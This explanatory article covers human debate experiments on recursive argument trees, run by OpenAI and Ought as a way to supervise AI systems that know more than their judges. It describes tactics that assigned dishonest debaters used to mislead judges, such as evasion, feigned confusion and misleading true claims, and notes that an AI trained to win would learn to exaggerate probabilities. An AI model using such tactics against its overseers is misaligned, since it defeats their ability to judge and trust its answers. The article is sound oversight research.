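# Human debate experiments on recursive argument trees and what they revealed

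## Argument trees and the idea of checking one path

In human debate experiments on recursive argument trees, people break the answer to a hard question into smaller and smaller claims and argue over them, while someone who knows less about the question tries to judge who is right. Researchers at OpenAI and at Ought, a nonprofit research lab, ran the main experiments in 2019 and 2020. They wanted a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, and they tried it on people first, without any AI system taking part.

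Developers train many AI systems to give answers that people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Writeup*, their account of OpenAI's work in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare relying on raters who can't to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist would have little reason to get the physics right. Asking for the full reasoning helps only if the layperson can follow it, and an expert's argument may have thousands of steps, where an error in any one could invalidate the conclusion.

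### An argument as a tree

Suppose a travel agent tells a customer that a week in Bali will cost less than $3,000. The customer has no time to price the whole trip, but a rival agent says the figure is too low. The first agent supports the claim with three others: travel will cost less than $1,500, lodging less than $1,000, and everything else less than $500. When questioned about travel, the agent splits that claim into flights under $1,300, airport transfers under $80, and passport and visa fees under $120.

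An argument tree lays out an answer as a root claim supported by subclaims, which are supported by further subclaims or evidence. The claims at the bottom are the leaves, and each should be small enough for the customer to check directly, like the fare on one flight.

The customer is the judge, who decides the debate and knows less about the question than the debaters do. In the experiments, the honest debater had to defend the correct answer truthfully, and the dishonest debater had to try to win with a worse answer, using any argument the rules permitted. If the flights really cost $1,700, the total rises to about $3,400, and the first agent is the dishonest debater. The rival disputes the claim about travel, the agent splits it into smaller claims, the rival disputes the one about flights, and the customer looks up the fare.

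A recursive debate proceeds by descent, which means picking one disputed claim and continuing the debate only on it, round after round, until reaching a leaf of the argument tree. Whoever wins the final, narrow round wins the whole debate. In the more familiar free-text debate, the two sides exchange unstructured messages and the judge weighs the entire transcript.

### Why one path might be enough

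The customer can learn a lot from this exchange without ever pricing the hotel. If all three parts of the trip come in under their limits, the total has to come in under $3,000. So if the total is really higher, at least one part must break its limit. The same reasoning applies one level down, and again below that, which means that a false root always has a chain of false claims running from it to some false leaf. An opponent who can see the chain just follows it. (The agent could also cheat in the split, say by leaving out the visa, so the opponent must be free to dispute whether the subclaims really add up to the claim above them.)

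Suppose the opponent follows a path of their choice to the bottom of the tree and the leaf there turns out to be true. The opponent wanted to win and could choose any branch at every fork, so they would have gone to a false leaf if there had been one. Their failure to find one is evidence that there are no false leaves, even in the parts of the tree nobody opened. Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI experiments, gave a similar description to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, in which one debater has a tree in their head and the other traverses it looking for a leaf with a flaw.

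The inference depends on who chooses the path. A customer who picked a path at random and found a correct airfare would learn almost nothing about the hotel.

The scheme is attractive because the tree grows exponentially with depth, while the judge's reading grows only linearly. If every claim splits into *b* subclaims and the tree is *d* levels deep, it has *b*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves, but the judge reads only about *d* rounds. With four subclaims per claim and ten levels, there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, leaves. A judge who spent one minute on each would need about two years without sleep. In the debate, the judge reads ten rounds, about forty short claims in all, and checks one leaf. An eleventh level would quadruple the number of leaves but add only one round. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same count in its mathematical treatment of debate,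 where exploring the full tree takes time *q*<sup>*d*</sup> for *q* subclaims per claim.

### Three assumptions

Checking one path depends on three assumptions that may not hold: the opponent can find the error, the claims keep fixed meanings, and the judge evaluates the leaf correctly.

Take the rival agent who has sold a hundred trips to Bali and knows that they always cost more than $3,000, but who can't say which item on this list is too cheap. At each fork the rival has to guess. In the tree with a million leaves, if only one leaf is false, guessing finds it about one time in a million. The rest of the time the judge sees a true leaf and draws exactly the wrong conclusion. (An argument built to put the opponent in this position is an obfuscated argument, and such arguments later became the main obstacle for the OpenAI team.)

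Shifts in meaning can be a bigger problem when the judge follows only one branch. For example, an agent might leave the passport fee out of its sums altogether. If the rival disputes the travel claim, the agent says the fee belongs under "everything else". If the rival disputes "everything else", the agent says the fee counts as travel. Either answer is fine by itself, and the judge never sees both.

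A judge who gets nearly every leaf right can still be misled, because a dishonest opponent also gets to choose the path. When the root is true, that opponent will look for a true leaf that the judge is likely to get wrong. If the judge errs on one leaf in a thousand, a tree with a million leaves still contains about a thousand such errors to exploit. The result therefore depends on how the judge does on the worst leaf the opponent can find, and average accuracy is a poor measure of that.

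The trip to Bali is also an easy case because prices add up. Many real conclusions rest on several pieces of weak evidence that someone has to weigh together. The researchers who first proposed debate for AI thought that focusing on one consideration works perfectly when the considerations combine by something like addition, but they were unsure whether it works in general.

### The 2018 proposal

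In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed a game for training AI systems. Two systems see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One side's win is the other's loss, so developers could train both by self-play, the method that took AlphaZero past human level at Go. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which the three researchers said only experiments could settle.

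Irving and colleagues also use a holiday as their example. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the customer's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. They never discuss beaches or hotel prices. The branches of this tree are possible replies, whereas the branches of an argument tree are supporting claims, but the two are similar, and in both cases the hope is that strong players will go straight to the considerations that decide the matter. Irving and colleagues compare debate to a game of Go between two professionals. An amateur can't tell which individual moves are good, but one finished game is decent evidence of who plays better.

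To see how far such a game could reach in principle, they replaced the human judge with a computer program *H* whose running time may grow only polynomially with the length of the question. Working alone, *H* can answer questions that are quick to solve. Given a proposed solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. Adding an opponent lets it settle harder questions. A two-move debate on question *q* tests whether Alice has some move *x* that holds up against every reply *y*, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

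For example, Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2<sup>*n*</sup> and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob picks a half that is wrong. She splits that half, he picks again, and after *n* halvings one number remains. The judge does some addition and subtraction and tests that number for primality. For *n* = 20, the range holds 1,048,576 numbers, as many as the leaves of the four-way tree above, and the debate takes twenty rounds. More recently, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge needs to look at grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

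Bob's job in the prime game is hard because he has to know how many primes each half contains, at every level, to say which half is wrong. The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who always play the best move, so Bob always knows these counts. This is the strongest form of the assumption that the opponent can find the error. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies and did not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

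The OpenAI team hoped that real debaters would need to open up only small, strategically chosen parts of a very large argument. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded in *Debate update* that this was "overly optimistic". Later theoretical work has partly revived the hope. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest side with limited computing power can beat a dishonest side with unlimited computing power, provided that the honest side can write out its reasoning in a form that people could check given enough time. Li and colleagues cover a broader class of problems, but only those whose answers don't depend on every subclaim being right.

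### Two trials with images

The 2018 paper's one proper experiment had no human participants. A search program played both debaters, who saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that served as judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. That share fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess, so a good part of the benefit came from making the dishonest debater commit to one answer.

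In the trial with people, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. The debaters could say anything and draw rectangles on a blank canvas. Each could also reveal one pixel, which was the only information guaranteed to be true. In the paper's example, Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they go on narrowing the dispute until a single pixel settles it.

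The honest player usually won, but these were informal games among colleagues, with no published win rate. The results are also confounded because people find it hard to invent a consistent picture on the spot. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post that accompanied the paper, mentions that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that a judge could ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to list details of the image. An AI debater might not have this difficulty. The photograph games show how descent is meant to feel when it goes well, and I would not put much more weight on them than that.

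### People in place of machines

The plan was for AI systems to debate, but in 2018 and 2019 they weren't capable enough. Irving and Askell described real debates in natural language as well beyond the systems of the day. They proposed using human debaters in place of the machines rather than waiting, because whether people are good enough judges is a question about people, and toy tasks that suited the AI of the time, such as video games, would never answer it. Having people play the machine's part is an old technique in human-computer interaction research, known as "Wizard of Oz".

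A future AI debater would think better than the judge, but no human volunteer does that reliably, so the experimenters look for debaters who know more than the judge because they have seen the picture, read the text or studied the subject. One debater also has to be told to lie, because people might otherwise be honest out of habit, and the experiment wouldn't show whether honesty wins. The 2018 proposal has no such instruction, and both systems may even defend the same answer. If the honest debater beats every liar the experimenters can find, then training a system to win should push it towards honesty. Barnes and colleagues also saw value in the opposite result, since a method that can't get helpful answers out of human experts will probably struggle with an AI that is far more capable than its judges.

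The experimenters must choose a question whose right answer they know, whose wrong answer sounds plausible, and whose full argument is too long for the debate. If the full argument fits, the honest debater can write it all out, and the debate doesn't have to follow a single path down the tree. A debate can still fail when the question meets these conditions. In an early attempt by Irving and Askell, two debaters argued a question from theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding and so didn't correct it. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions during the debate.

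The OpenAI team moved on to physics problems. Ought (2020) asked people to judge single steps of argument trees about movie reviews without seeing the rest of the tree. Most later experiments did not use argument trees. Parrish and colleagues (2022) and Michael and colleagues (2023) kept human debaters, while Khan and colleagues (2024), Kenton and colleagues (2024) and Rahman and colleagues (2025) used language models instead. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) also used language models as debaters.

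| Date | Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Argument tree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues, photographs | People | People | No |
| 2019 | Barnes and colleagues, physics | People | People | Not at first, then yes |
| 2020 | Ought, movie reviews | People | People, one step each | Yes, without descent |
| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano, physics | People | People | Yes |
| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues | People | People | No |
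| 2023 | Michael and colleagues | People | People | No |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues | AI models | AI models and people | No |
| 2024 | Kenton and colleagues | AI models | AI models | No |
| 2025 | Rahman and colleagues | AI models | AI models and people | No |
| 2026 | Carro and colleagues | AI models | AI models and people | No |
| 2026 | Liu and colleagues | AI models | People | No |

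## The OpenAI set-up and why free-text debates failed

The OpenAI team needed a subject in which a few people know the right answer and can explain it in ordinary words to people who don't. They tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full while the judge saw only short quotations. They settled on physics because its concepts confuse lay judges, and Barnes and colleagues thought debate would eventually have to handle such concepts.

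Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, L. C. Epstein's book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little mathematics. The debaters were researchers and contractors who understood the puzzles well, and the judges knew little physics. The operation was small, and Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for it. Debaters played to win, and the team changed the rules when dishonesty was a winning strategy. In at least one debate, Barnes argued both sides.

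### The ice cube with a bubble in it

In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When the cube melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so a 100-gram ice cube without the bubble displaces 100 grams of water, or 100 millilitres. The cube takes up about 109 millilitres because ice is less dense than water, and the extra 9 or so stick out at the top. When the cube melts, it becomes 100 grams of water and exactly fills the space it had occupied below the surface, so the level doesn't change. *Melting ice*, a very short physics handout from Oberlin College, explains this too.

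If the same 100 grams of ice contains a 30-millilitre air bubble, its volume grows to 139 millilitres but its weight barely changes, so it still displaces 100 millilitres of water and floats higher. When it melts, the air escapes and the ice becomes 100 millilitres of water, so the water level stays the same.

Wrong answers to this puzzle can sound very good. neorich, in *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, a post on a physics forum, had read the book's answer and still wasn't convinced. Air weighs something, neorich argues, so the iceberg must displace a little extra water to hold the air up. The air then drifts away as the ice melts, and the level should fall. The mistake is easy to miss: the atmosphere also holds things up. A cube with a bubble sticks out further and pushes aside more air, and the lift from that air cancels the weight of the air inside. (The effect would be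 tiny anyway, since a litre of air weighs little more than a gram.)

The book's version has three icebergs in three full baths. One contains air, one contains unfrozen water and one contains a railway spike, and only the spike changes the water level when the ice melts. An 80-gram iron spike displaces 80 millilitres of water while the ice carries it, but only about 10 once it sinks to the bottom, so the level falls. A judge who has just understood this may well believe that the air bubble matters too, and a dishonest debater can exploit that mistake.

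### Choosing the questions

Barnes and colleagues looked for puzzles that smart, attentive people often get wrong and that their debaters reliably get right. The experimenters also had to understand each puzzle so they could follow which claims were false and how the parts of an argument fitted together. They avoided puzzles that a single insight would settle. They also avoided heavy mathematics, partly because they were already fairly confident that debate would work there.

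The bubble problem comes close to breaking that last rule, because a few sentences explain it to anyone who already trusts that a floating object displaces its own weight. But a lay judge doesn't know how far to trust that idea, and hears a second expert use it to reach a different answer. The team wanted easy cases like this, where debate should work but doesn't, because they make it easier to see what went wrong.

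The debaters also had to understand why an answer was correct, not just have seen that it was. This ruled out a question about slinkies, the loose coiled springs sold as toys. Videos show beyond doubt what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. An honest debater could only have said "I have seen it happen," which gives an opponent no argument tree to explore. Dropping the question was reasonable, but it limits what the experiments can show, because a lot of expert knowledge also rests on observation without an explanation. Barnes later told Filan that debate works badly for rules of thumb that an expert trusts because they have always worked, since checking one would mean going back through all the cases.

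The last requirement was a single clear answer, and several promising puzzles failed it. When the team tried to write the dishonest side's argument, they found that the wording allowed a reasonable case for a different answer. The ice cube puzzle has the same weakness if "water" could mean seawater, because the debaters could spend the whole debate on which kind of water was meant. Seawater is denser than fresh water, so a 100-gram cube displaces less than 98 millilitres of it but melts into 100, and the level rises slightly.

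To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano added a question-definer, whom the debaters could ask what the original question meant and whose answer was final. The question-definer saw these queries but never the debate. They could read other problems from the same set to learn which simplifications the author usually makes, but they could not see the answer to the problem under debate. They also could not be someone who knew more physics than a judge, presumably because an expert might have given the answer away by how they read the wording. The question-definer could not rule on what the debaters' own phrases meant, and disputes over what a debater had meant by "the iceberg" later became a serious problem.

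### The first design

In the first design, the debaters took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters, with almost no other structure. The team planned to show the finished transcripts to large numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was how often judges picked the right answer before reading anything. The harder one was how often they picked it after reading a single explanation, which might argue for the right or the wrong answer. Beating the harder baseline would suggest that having an opponent helps, whereas a debate that beat only the easier one might have taught the judge no more than a single expert could.

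The workers tried to finish each task as fast as possible, even after the team had screened for smart ones, and the team could learn very little about debate from judges who skimmed the transcript. The team also suspected that judges needed to be able to talk to the debaters.

Irving and Askell's second computer science debate, the one with an interactive judge, had suggested as much. It was about how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. The dishonest debater claimed to have a fast algorithm. The honest debater asked for the exact operation behind it, then showed that after one step the probabilities no longer added up to one. The judge and everyone who later read the transcript correctly identified the dishonest debater.

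Debate is supposed to produce this sort of narrowing, and here it happened without any rules for descent. But this was one debate, which Irving and Askell offered as an illustration, not as data, and it went off on various tangents before reaching the disagreement that decided it.

The physics debates went less well, and they still didn't work reliably after the team brought in better judges and let them interact with the debaters. Even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them didn't solve the problem. Barnes and colleagues give no tallies, so nobody outside the team can say how often these judges were wrong, but the team could no longer blame careless workers.

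### A harder target

The team dropped the baselines and instead aimed for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They also wanted everyone involved to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage.

In theory a lower figure would be enough if honest debaters beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time. But nobody can try every strategy, and honest debaters could easily average, say, 65% against people who are new to lying about physics and still lose nearly every time to one particular trick.

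The higher target also makes failure quicker to spot. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from chance takes around 200 judgments. But if judges were right 90% of the time, they would get three or more of the first five debates wrong less than 1% of the time, so a handful of debates can be enough to show that the rules need changing. By the last months of 2019, the team was running most of its debates internally, because failures were still so easy to find that outsiders would have added little.

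### Finding people to judge, and people to lie

The later work also had trouble with the quality of its outside judges. Barnes and Christiano tried workers from Positly, a service that recruits participants for online studies, and got poor judgments, at least partly because the workers were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning.

They then wrote a short critical-reasoning test and paired it with a physics quiz whose problems were much easier than the ones in the debates. They accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one physics problem wrong. The second condition keeps the gap in physics ability between judge and debaters. Someone who finds physics easy might solve the puzzle alone, and their verdict would then not be evidence about the debate.

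Selecting judges this strictly may be necessary. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate could improve the answers of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen those of weaker judges, because debaters learn to exploit whatever weaknesses they find. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition, and they didn't know which side of the threshold most people were on. If they were right, anyone who used debate to train an AI system would need to screen judges too, and a good result with screened judges would be weak evidence of how well debate works with ordinary ones.

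By August 2020 the team was again selecting judges through Mechanical Turk and wanted more skilled dishonest debaters. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes invited outsiders to play that role against honest debaters the team had trained. The ideal volunteer was good at physics, argument and deception, and believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. The questions were mostly harder problems from the first few sections of *Thinking Physics*, plus a few puzzles about probability and statistics. Judges now had five minutes to judge only the final round, whereas the 2019 target had been ten minutes for the whole debate.

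The honest debaters were to earn $30 an hour and ideally practise for at least five hours a week over two months or more. Barnes offered the dishonest debaters no pay at first, though prizes for dishonest wins might follow. Paid, practised honest debaters would have an advantage over unpaid newcomers, so a dishonest win would be more informative than an honest one.

### How dishonest debaters got away

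In the free-text debates of 2019, nothing required the dishonest debater to answer questions, and when the honest debater asked about a weak part of the argument, the dishonest one often wrote about something else. After a few exchanges, the judge had trouble remembering which objections had been answered. In many debates, both debaters ended up repeating slightly different versions of their most compelling point.

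A more skilful way to evade a question was to pretend not to understand it. In one debate about the icebergs, the honest debater got the dishonest debater to agree on one point, then asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. This seems like a good question, because ice with a bubble in it is an extreme case of uneven density, and a "yes" would have conceded most of the argument. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, and also asked why two of the icebergs should have the same answer when their densities differed.

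The honest debater now had to explain two things in 350 characters, while the dishonest debater had explained nothing. A lay judge would find it hard to hold this against the dishonest debater, because people who ask for clarification often need it, and a curious judge might have asked the same question about densities.

Dishonest debaters also won by choosing how to break the problem down. Every claim they made could then be true. neorich's argument was sincere, but a liar could use it almost unchanged:

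- The cube consists of ice and air.
- The air weighs something.
- When the cube melts, the ice turns into water and the air leaves.

All three claims are true, and they seem to imply that the level must fall. An honest debater has no false claim to point to, so they have to say that something is missing and then explain the lift from the surrounding air to a judge who has just followed a simple argument to its end. Barnes and colleagues describe individually true claims inside a misleading framework as a common form of the dishonest argument.

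The debates also seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater had made a compelling case and the honest debater could only criticise it than when the roles were reversed. Presumably a judge finds it easier to accept a complete explanation than a list of complaints about one. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had warned the team about this problem, which is familiar to people who take part in policy debate, a form of competitive debating. The team also worried that going first or last might be an advantage.

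The team responded by having both debaters write at the same time, each arguing their own case and attacking the other's. That dealt with the unequal roles, but a debater could still avoid a question. The team considered formal styles of argument and making debaters commit to claims in advance, and eventually adopted rules that force the debate to continue on one disputed claim.

Barnes and Christiano also found obfuscated arguments in some free-text debates, but it was less clear how much these helped the dishonest debater, because he or she already had many simpler ways to cause confusion.

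### Why a more attentive judge would not be enough

In the 2021 interview, Filan asked whether people need more structure only because they find the arguments hard to follow. If so, a sharper judge would notice when a debater had left a question unanswered and mark them down for it. Barnes thought the problem was "a bit more fundamental than that."

Suppose two physicists debate a problem that the judge doesn't understand at all, and each says that the other's argument contains a flaw. The judge can read every word closely and still be unable to tell which flaw is real, because that depends on the physics. Keeping a list of unanswered questions provides only weak evidence, since an honest debater limited to 350 characters will also leave questions unanswered, especially if the opponent keeps asking pointless ones.

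A judge who picks which alleged flaw to investigate is therefore guessing, and has to guess again at each new level of detail. If there are two alleged flaws at each level and only one is real, the judge has a one in sixteen chance of choosing correctly four times in a row. An extra hour of reading doesn't improve those odds much, which may be why the patient judges in 2019 did poorly.

In the cases Barnes had in mind, both debaters know which mistake is real, so they know which line of questioning will eventually expose a lie and which will lead nowhere. Barnes therefore let the debaters decide where the debate goes next, but made whoever decides lose a small part of their score. Without this penalty, a dishonest debater could keep steering towards irrelevant questions and force a draw.

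## Rules for choosing which disputed claim to pursue

The fee for choosing was added fairly late. Under the first full set of rules, which Barnes and colleagues published in early 2020, the dishonest debater chose the path without a fee.

### One round, step by step

Every round is about a claim and an objection to it. One debater defends the claim, the other defends the objection, and a depth limit fixes how many more rounds there can be. A round goes like this:

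1. Both debaters write an argument for their side at the same time. Each argument consists of two to four claims. Together with the claim or objection they support, these can't exceed 250 characters.
2. Both debaters then object to each other's arguments, again at the same time. They can make as many objections as fit into another 250 characters, either to a single claim or to the structure of the whole argument.
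3. If the depth limit is above zero, each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. If anyone has challenged an objection, the debate descends into one of the challenged ones. The depth limit falls by one, and whoever wins the new round wins the whole debate.
5. If nobody has challenged anything, or the depth limit has reached zero, the judge decides. They can read the earlier rounds to understand what the last one is about, but they should judge the last one.

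The judge only has to decide whether the final claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection attached, not who argued better overall.

A debater who challenges an objection may have to stake the whole debate on it. Conceding is less risky, but the judge will then read the argument with the objection included.

The character limits keep the judge's reading short. Two arguments and two sets of objections total at most 1,000 characters a round, or about 170 words, so ten rounds come to about 1,700 words. Most people could read that in the ten minutes the team allowed in 2019 and have a minute or two left to think. To save space, debaters could give a phrase a number and then use the number instead.

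### Letting the dishonest debater choose

Barnes and colleagues had not settled who should choose among the challenged objections in step 4. In the meantime, to be conservative, they let the dishonest debater choose. If honest debaters still win when their opponent chooses at every turn, they should also win under a fairer rule.

This choice can work if the honest debater makes only true claims and sound objections. Every challenged objection is then either a sound objection to the dishonest argument or a bad objection to the honest one. Whichever the dishonest debater picks, the honest debater starts the next round on the right side of the dispute, and the same is true in the round after that. The choice may otherwise look strange, since checking one path works only if the person looking for the error can steer towards it.

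The dishonest debater can still pick the dispute that the judge is most likely to get wrong. The honest debater also has to spot every error in the opponent's argument, because an error they don't object to never gets onto the list of disputes.

The rule makes sense only in an experiment, where the organisers have assigned the roles and know who is lying. Developers who train two AI debaters don't know this. In their December 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano mention an alternative in which both debaters propose which claim to pursue next and one of the two proposals is chosen at random.

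### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a dispute about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The honest debater correctly objects that there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

| Round | Numbers in dispute | Dishonest count | Honest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | 5 | 4 |
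| 3 | 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 |

By the third round, the judge has only five numbers to check. Six, eight and ten are even, nine is three times three, and that leaves seven. The dishonest debater loses, and the judge never has to check a number above 10.

The dishonest count is one too high in every row because the dishonest debater has to put the extra prime in one of the two halves at each split. Here the debater first puts it in the lower half, which leaves the correct count of four primes for 11 to 20. At the next split, the debater puts it in 6 to 10, which leaves the correct count of three primes up to 5.

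The dishonest debater can also be vague about whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, the range contains two primes, 5 and 7, but 5 is then counted in both halves, and the two counts no longer add up to the count for the numbers up to 10. The honest debater can get a definition through cross-examination, which means asking a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The answer is "more than 5 and up to 10", which makes the count of two false. If the answer had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the addition instead.

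Letting the dishonest debater choose which claim to pursue wouldn't help them much here. They could claim that there are five primes between 11 and 20 and steer the debate to that claim, but to defend it they would need a prime that doesn't exist.

Anyone can count the primes up to 20. The honest debater knows where the extra prime is, and the judge can check the last step without trusting either debater.

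### True claims that mislead

Over the following year, the team found several ways to beat or stall these rules. Barnes and Christiano list each failure and the rule they adopted to address it.

One problem was arguments in which every claim is true but the conclusion doesn't follow, such as the one about the weight of the air in the ice cube. Descending into a single claim can make this worse, because the honest debater has to pick one to dispute and the dishonest debater can truthfully defend any of them.

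The 2019 rules already allowed objections to the structure of an argument. The later version added the question "Given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better?" to every argument. The honest debater can pursue that question and explain that the argument leaves out the lift from the surrounding air.

A question like this is harder to break into smaller parts than a count of primes. The judge has to keep several claims in mind and consider what might be missing from them, and the honest debater has to supply the missing physics in about 250 characters. The extra question gives the honest debater a place to make the point, but the point can still be hard to follow.

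### Comparing answers

Barnes and Christiano also stopped asking judges whether claims were true. Their example is an old philosophers' puzzle, the sentence "The King of France is bald." France has no king, so debaters could spend all their rounds arguing over whether the sentence is false or neither true nor false.

Under the new rule, each debater breaks the problem into subquestions and answers them, and the opponent can propose a different answer to any subquestion. The judge picks the better answer. If the question is "Is the king of France bald?", "France has no king" is clearly a better answer than "yes, he's bald", and the judge can pick it without settling the philosophical question of how to treat claims about things that don't exist.

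The better of two answers can still be bad, though, and some answers are hard to compare. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, a discussion on an online forum for AI safety researchers, abramdemski (2020) notes that the judge may have to work out whether two answers really differ, whether both could be right, and how to weigh arguments that rely on quite different concepts. Rohin Shah, another participant, thought that having both debaters answer the same question makes the comparison meaningfully easier, but agreed that it might not be easy.

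### Paying to choose the path

The fee for choosing the path is meant to prevent forced draws, which worried the team as much as dishonest wins, Barnes told Filan. When the choice is random, a dishonest debater can repeat the same question on every turn, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can check.

At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to pay the fee. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is willing, that debater chooses which disputed claim to pursue. If both are willing, one of them is picked at random to choose.

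A made-up example shows why this favours a debater who knows where the error is. Suppose a debater earns *V* points for exposing an error, gives up *c* points each round to choose the path, and is *d* rounds away from the error. The debater's net gain is *V* − *cd*, so pursuing the error makes sense only if *cd* is less than *V*. If *V* is 100 and *c* is 5, reaching an error ten rounds away uses 50 points and leaves a gain of 50. Reaching an error 25 rounds away would use 125 points, so the debater should leave it alone. A dishonest debater who chooses the path ten times to attack a sound argument loses 50 points and finds no error.

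Even in the tree with a million leaves, a debater who knows the correct path needs only ten choices, so any fee per choice below a tenth of the prize is small enough.

A debater who isn't sure where the error is does much worse. If their chance of reaching it is *p*, their expected gain is *pV* − *cd*, so they should pay only if *p* is greater than *cd*/*V*. In the ten-round example, *p* must exceed 50%. A debater who has no idea which one of a million leaves is false shouldn't pay.

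The fee also leaves some room for stalling. Suppose the honest debater needs to choose ten times, the dishonest debater always offers the fee too, and each of the dishonest debater's choices wastes a round. The debate will then take about twenty rounds on average, and might reach the depth limit first. A debater who expects to lose may be willing to spend points on stalling if a draw is scored better than a defeat, so the fee can't be too small either.

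Circular arguments, in which a debater supports X with Y and Y with X, are a similar worry. Christiano, replying to abramdemski, thought they wouldn't be very appealing, because the judge would still be unsure at the bottom of such a debate, and that uncertainty would carry back up to the original question.

By July 2020 the team had also changed what happens after a descent. Under the 2019 rules, if a debate about X turned into a debate about Y, the result on Y alone decided it. Christiano described newer rules in which the debaters settle Y and then return to X, where they can make new arguments or concede. But a debater who has made an untenable claim about X still receives a penalty for it, in addition to what they won or lost on Y.

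### Scoring probabilities

Experts often can't say for certain whether a claim is true, so the debaters need to be able to give probabilities. But if only winning counts, a debater can benefit from exaggerating them. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. An AI system trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate in this way.

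Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by giving the probability they believe. One common rule scores a debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever turned out to be true.

Out of 100 claims like the one in the example, about 98 are true. The dishonest debater, who exaggerates, scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one on each true claim (using natural logarithms) and about 5.3 points less on each of the two false ones. The dishonest debater therefore gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6, finishing roughly 8.6 points behind.

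Such a score works for weather forecasts because everyone finds out whether it rained. In a debate, the score has to depend on the judge's opinion instead, and a lay judge may not be able to distinguish 98% from 99.99%. Barnes and Christiano encountered this difficulty when they wrote out honest argument trees for their physics problems. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest answer at the leaves, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

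### Answers that depend on each other

Scoring each answer separately causes another problem. Suppose the dishonest debater makes two claims, A and B, which together imply that the honest answer is wrong. The honest debater is sure of their own answer for other reasons, so they know A and B can't both be true, but not which one is false.

If the honest debater gives each claim a 50% chance, the judge may multiply the two and conclude there is a 25% chance that both are true. The debater thinks that chance is zero but cannot express this by rating each claim separately.

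Barnes and Christiano's solution was to have both debaters answer each question as if its author's earlier answers were right. The honest debater can now give A a 50% chance and, assuming A is true, give B a 0% chance. These multiply to zero.

This would help the rival travel agent who knows that the total is too low but can't say which item is wrong, because the rival can now state that belief precisely. But the judge may have a hard time checking it. If A is false, debating B on the assumption that A is true means debating what would follow from a false claim. The rival also still can't show the customer which price is wrong.

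### What a missing objection means

A judge who sees one path has to decide what to believe about the claims nobody disputed. Barnes told Filan that a transcript shouldn't necessarily convince anyone by itself. It is convincing only to someone who assumes the unchallenged answers are correct.

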